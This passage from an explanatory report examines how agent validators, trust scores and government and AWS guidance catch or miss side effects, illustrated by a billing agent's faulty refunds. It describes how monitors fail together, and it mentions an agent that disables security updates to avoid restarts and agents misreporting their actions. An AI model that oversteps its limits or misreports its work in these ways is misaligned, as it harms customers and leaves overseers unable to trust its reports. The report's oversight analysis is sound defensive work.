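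If the money has already gone out, paying the 2 missing customers brings the cost to $1,440. To get back to $1,200, the company would have to charge 8 customers again, including 3 who were waiting for a refund because it had charged them twice. Many companies would probably write off the extra $240, but a person should make that decision.

Running the whole task again would be a bad way to fix a batch that has already been paid, because the agent might refund the 38 correct customers a second time. Idempotency keys can prevent this, but only if they stay the same between runs. AWS's *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* suggests building each key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. Such keys would have stopped the 3 repeats within the original run, but if a second run gets a new workflow identifier, its keys will be new too and won't prevent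 repeat refunds. A key built from the identifier of the duplicate charge would be the same in both runs. Neither kind of key stops the 5 refunds to the wrong customers, because each of those was a new request.

### How much work does this leave for people?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks and 4.1% of them have side effects, the rate among successful runs on SABench's clear tasks. Its validator catches 90% of the runs with side effects and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. (This is optimistic for a model judge, since none came close to it on side effects in AgentRewardBench.) Then

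runs with side effects = 10,000 × 0.041 = 410

found = 410 × 0.90 = 369

missed = 410 − 369 = 41

false alarms = 9,590 × 0.05 ≈ 480

People have to review about 849 runs, and more than half of those turn out to be fine. At 10 minutes each, the reviews take about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of one person's work.

The true rate could easily be different, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* warns against extending its rates from office work to other fields. The next calculation uses the same method with other assumptions, but still assumes that the validator catches 90% of the runs with side effects.

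| Runs with side effects | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 5% | 369 | 41 | 480 | 43% |
| 4.1% | 1% | 369 | 41 | 96 | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 15.2% | 5% | 1,368 | 152 | 424 | 76% |

As agents improve, real problems become rarer but the number of false alarms hardly changes, so reviewing gets duller and mistakes become easier to make. If reviewers in the first case approve one in five of the real problems they see, another 74 bad results get through, nearly twice as many as the validator missed. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* likewise says that teams weaken or switch off filters for sensitive content if they block too much.

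A company can shorten the queue by letting software handle the clear cases. If an exact comparison finds a second refund for the same charge while the refunds are on hold, the software can discard the duplicate without asking anyone. The unclear cases are harder. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the software around agents, lists selective checking as an open problem, since it has to be done at a reasonable cost and without interrupting agents or reversing their work too often.

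### Why a second validator may add little

Adding another validator seems like an obvious way to catch the 41 missed runs. How much it helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases:

missed by both = 410 × 0.10 × s

where s is the share of the first validator's misses that the second also misses. If the second validator misses 10% and its misses are unrelated to the first's, s is 0.10 and only about 4 bad runs get through. If s is 0.80, about 33 get through. If they miss exactly the same runs, the number is still 41.

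The second validator may also raise false alarms. If either validator can flag a run and their false alarms are unrelated, the total rises from 480 to about 935. In the worst case under this rule, the two validators miss the same problems but raise different false alarms, so people have to review about 1,330 runs instead of 849 without catching any more bad runs. Requiring both validators to flag a run would reduce false alarms to about 24 if those are unrelated, but if their misses are also unrelated, the pair would catch only 332 of the 410 bad runs.

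*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which two checkers missed all the same errors. The researchers made four faulty versions of each of six valid evidence files about computer-network tasks. One version contained an outdated snapshot, for example, and another presented a monitoring summary as the direct output of a device. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every file three times. Both accepted all six valid files and all 24 faulty ones, so adding the second model didn't catch any more faulty files.

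A small rule-based checker accepted the six sound files and rejected all 24 faulty ones. The researchers had written it for exactly those four kinds of fault, so it would probably miss others. But it failed in different places from the models, so it is worth having as a second check.

Giving validators different evidence can help in the same way. Suppose the reply confirming a refund gets lost, the agent issues the refund again, and the company's database records only one of the two. Two validators that read only that database will both pass the run, however different they are, but a validator that reads the payment processor's records will find the second refund.

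### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends auditing tasks after execution and being able to reverse them. It also advises companies to confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, and to have independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs. If a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and pass it to a person. High-impact actions need human approval beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

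This would catch the refund mistakes only if the agent misreported them. If it claimed to have made 40 refunds, a log showing 46 refunds would expose the error. If it correctly reported 46, the report would match the log, and the mistakes would go unnoticed because neither contains the list of 40 duplicate charges.

The agencies don't recommend comparing the final state with an approved outcome. Their closest recommendation is to compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This could reveal an agent with the wrong goal, but the billing agent had the right goal and carried it out badly. The agencies also recommend rollback, but only to an earlier version of the agent's behaviour, which wouldn't reverse a wrong refund. They suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs, which may achieve little if the agents miss the same errors. The guidance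 gives no error rates for the checks and no estimate of how many alerts people would have to review.

The guidance is about cyber security, which explains some of these gaps. The agencies do recognise the underlying problem, and describe an agent that is told to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, where a missed side effect should matter less. But side effects can still harm people in tasks that sound low-risk, such as booking a gym class, where a stranger lost a place on a waiting list.

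In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested logging outcomes as well as actions. These logs give a validator better records, but someone still has to define the approved outcome to compare them with.

### AWS's design guidance

AWS's *Appendix A* lists 150 best practices for AI agents. No practice's title mentions checking all of a task's changes against what the user approved, but several practices cover part of that check.

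AWS's *Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing a task into stages and checking the format and quality of each stage's output before the next one begins. The billing agent could first produce a list of customers to refund. A list of 43 names in the right format would pass a format check, so the check would also have to compare the names with the duplicate charges. That comparison would find the 2 missing customers and the 5 wrong ones before any money moved. The 3 repeat refunds would still happen later, during payment.

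AWS's *Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends scoring a sample of live interactions and watching for a decline. This is a good way to notice that an agent is getting worse, but it doesn't give a verdict on every task, so the refund batch might not be checked.

The trust score comes closer, because AWS's software scores the outcome of every tool call and saves the state from before each action. However, AWS writes that "post-execution evaluation cannot undo damage" and relies on checks before each call to prevent it. The score covers an agent's last 50 actions. Suppose these are the 46 refunds and 4 correct actions, accuracy is simply the share of correct actions, and every other score is perfect. Accuracy is then 42 out of 50, or 84%, and the total is

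0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 100 = 96

This would keep the agent in the highest tier, where it has full access and people review its work only afterwards. Losing a few points for the unnecessary retries wouldn't change that.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what actually happened. If the records for one type of operation are good for long enough, people can review those operations afterwards instead of approving them in advance. This is sensible, but the record of what happened has to cover the whole task. If it contains only the results of individual calls, the billing agent will be credited with 46 successes and may be allowed to make the next batch of refunds without approval.
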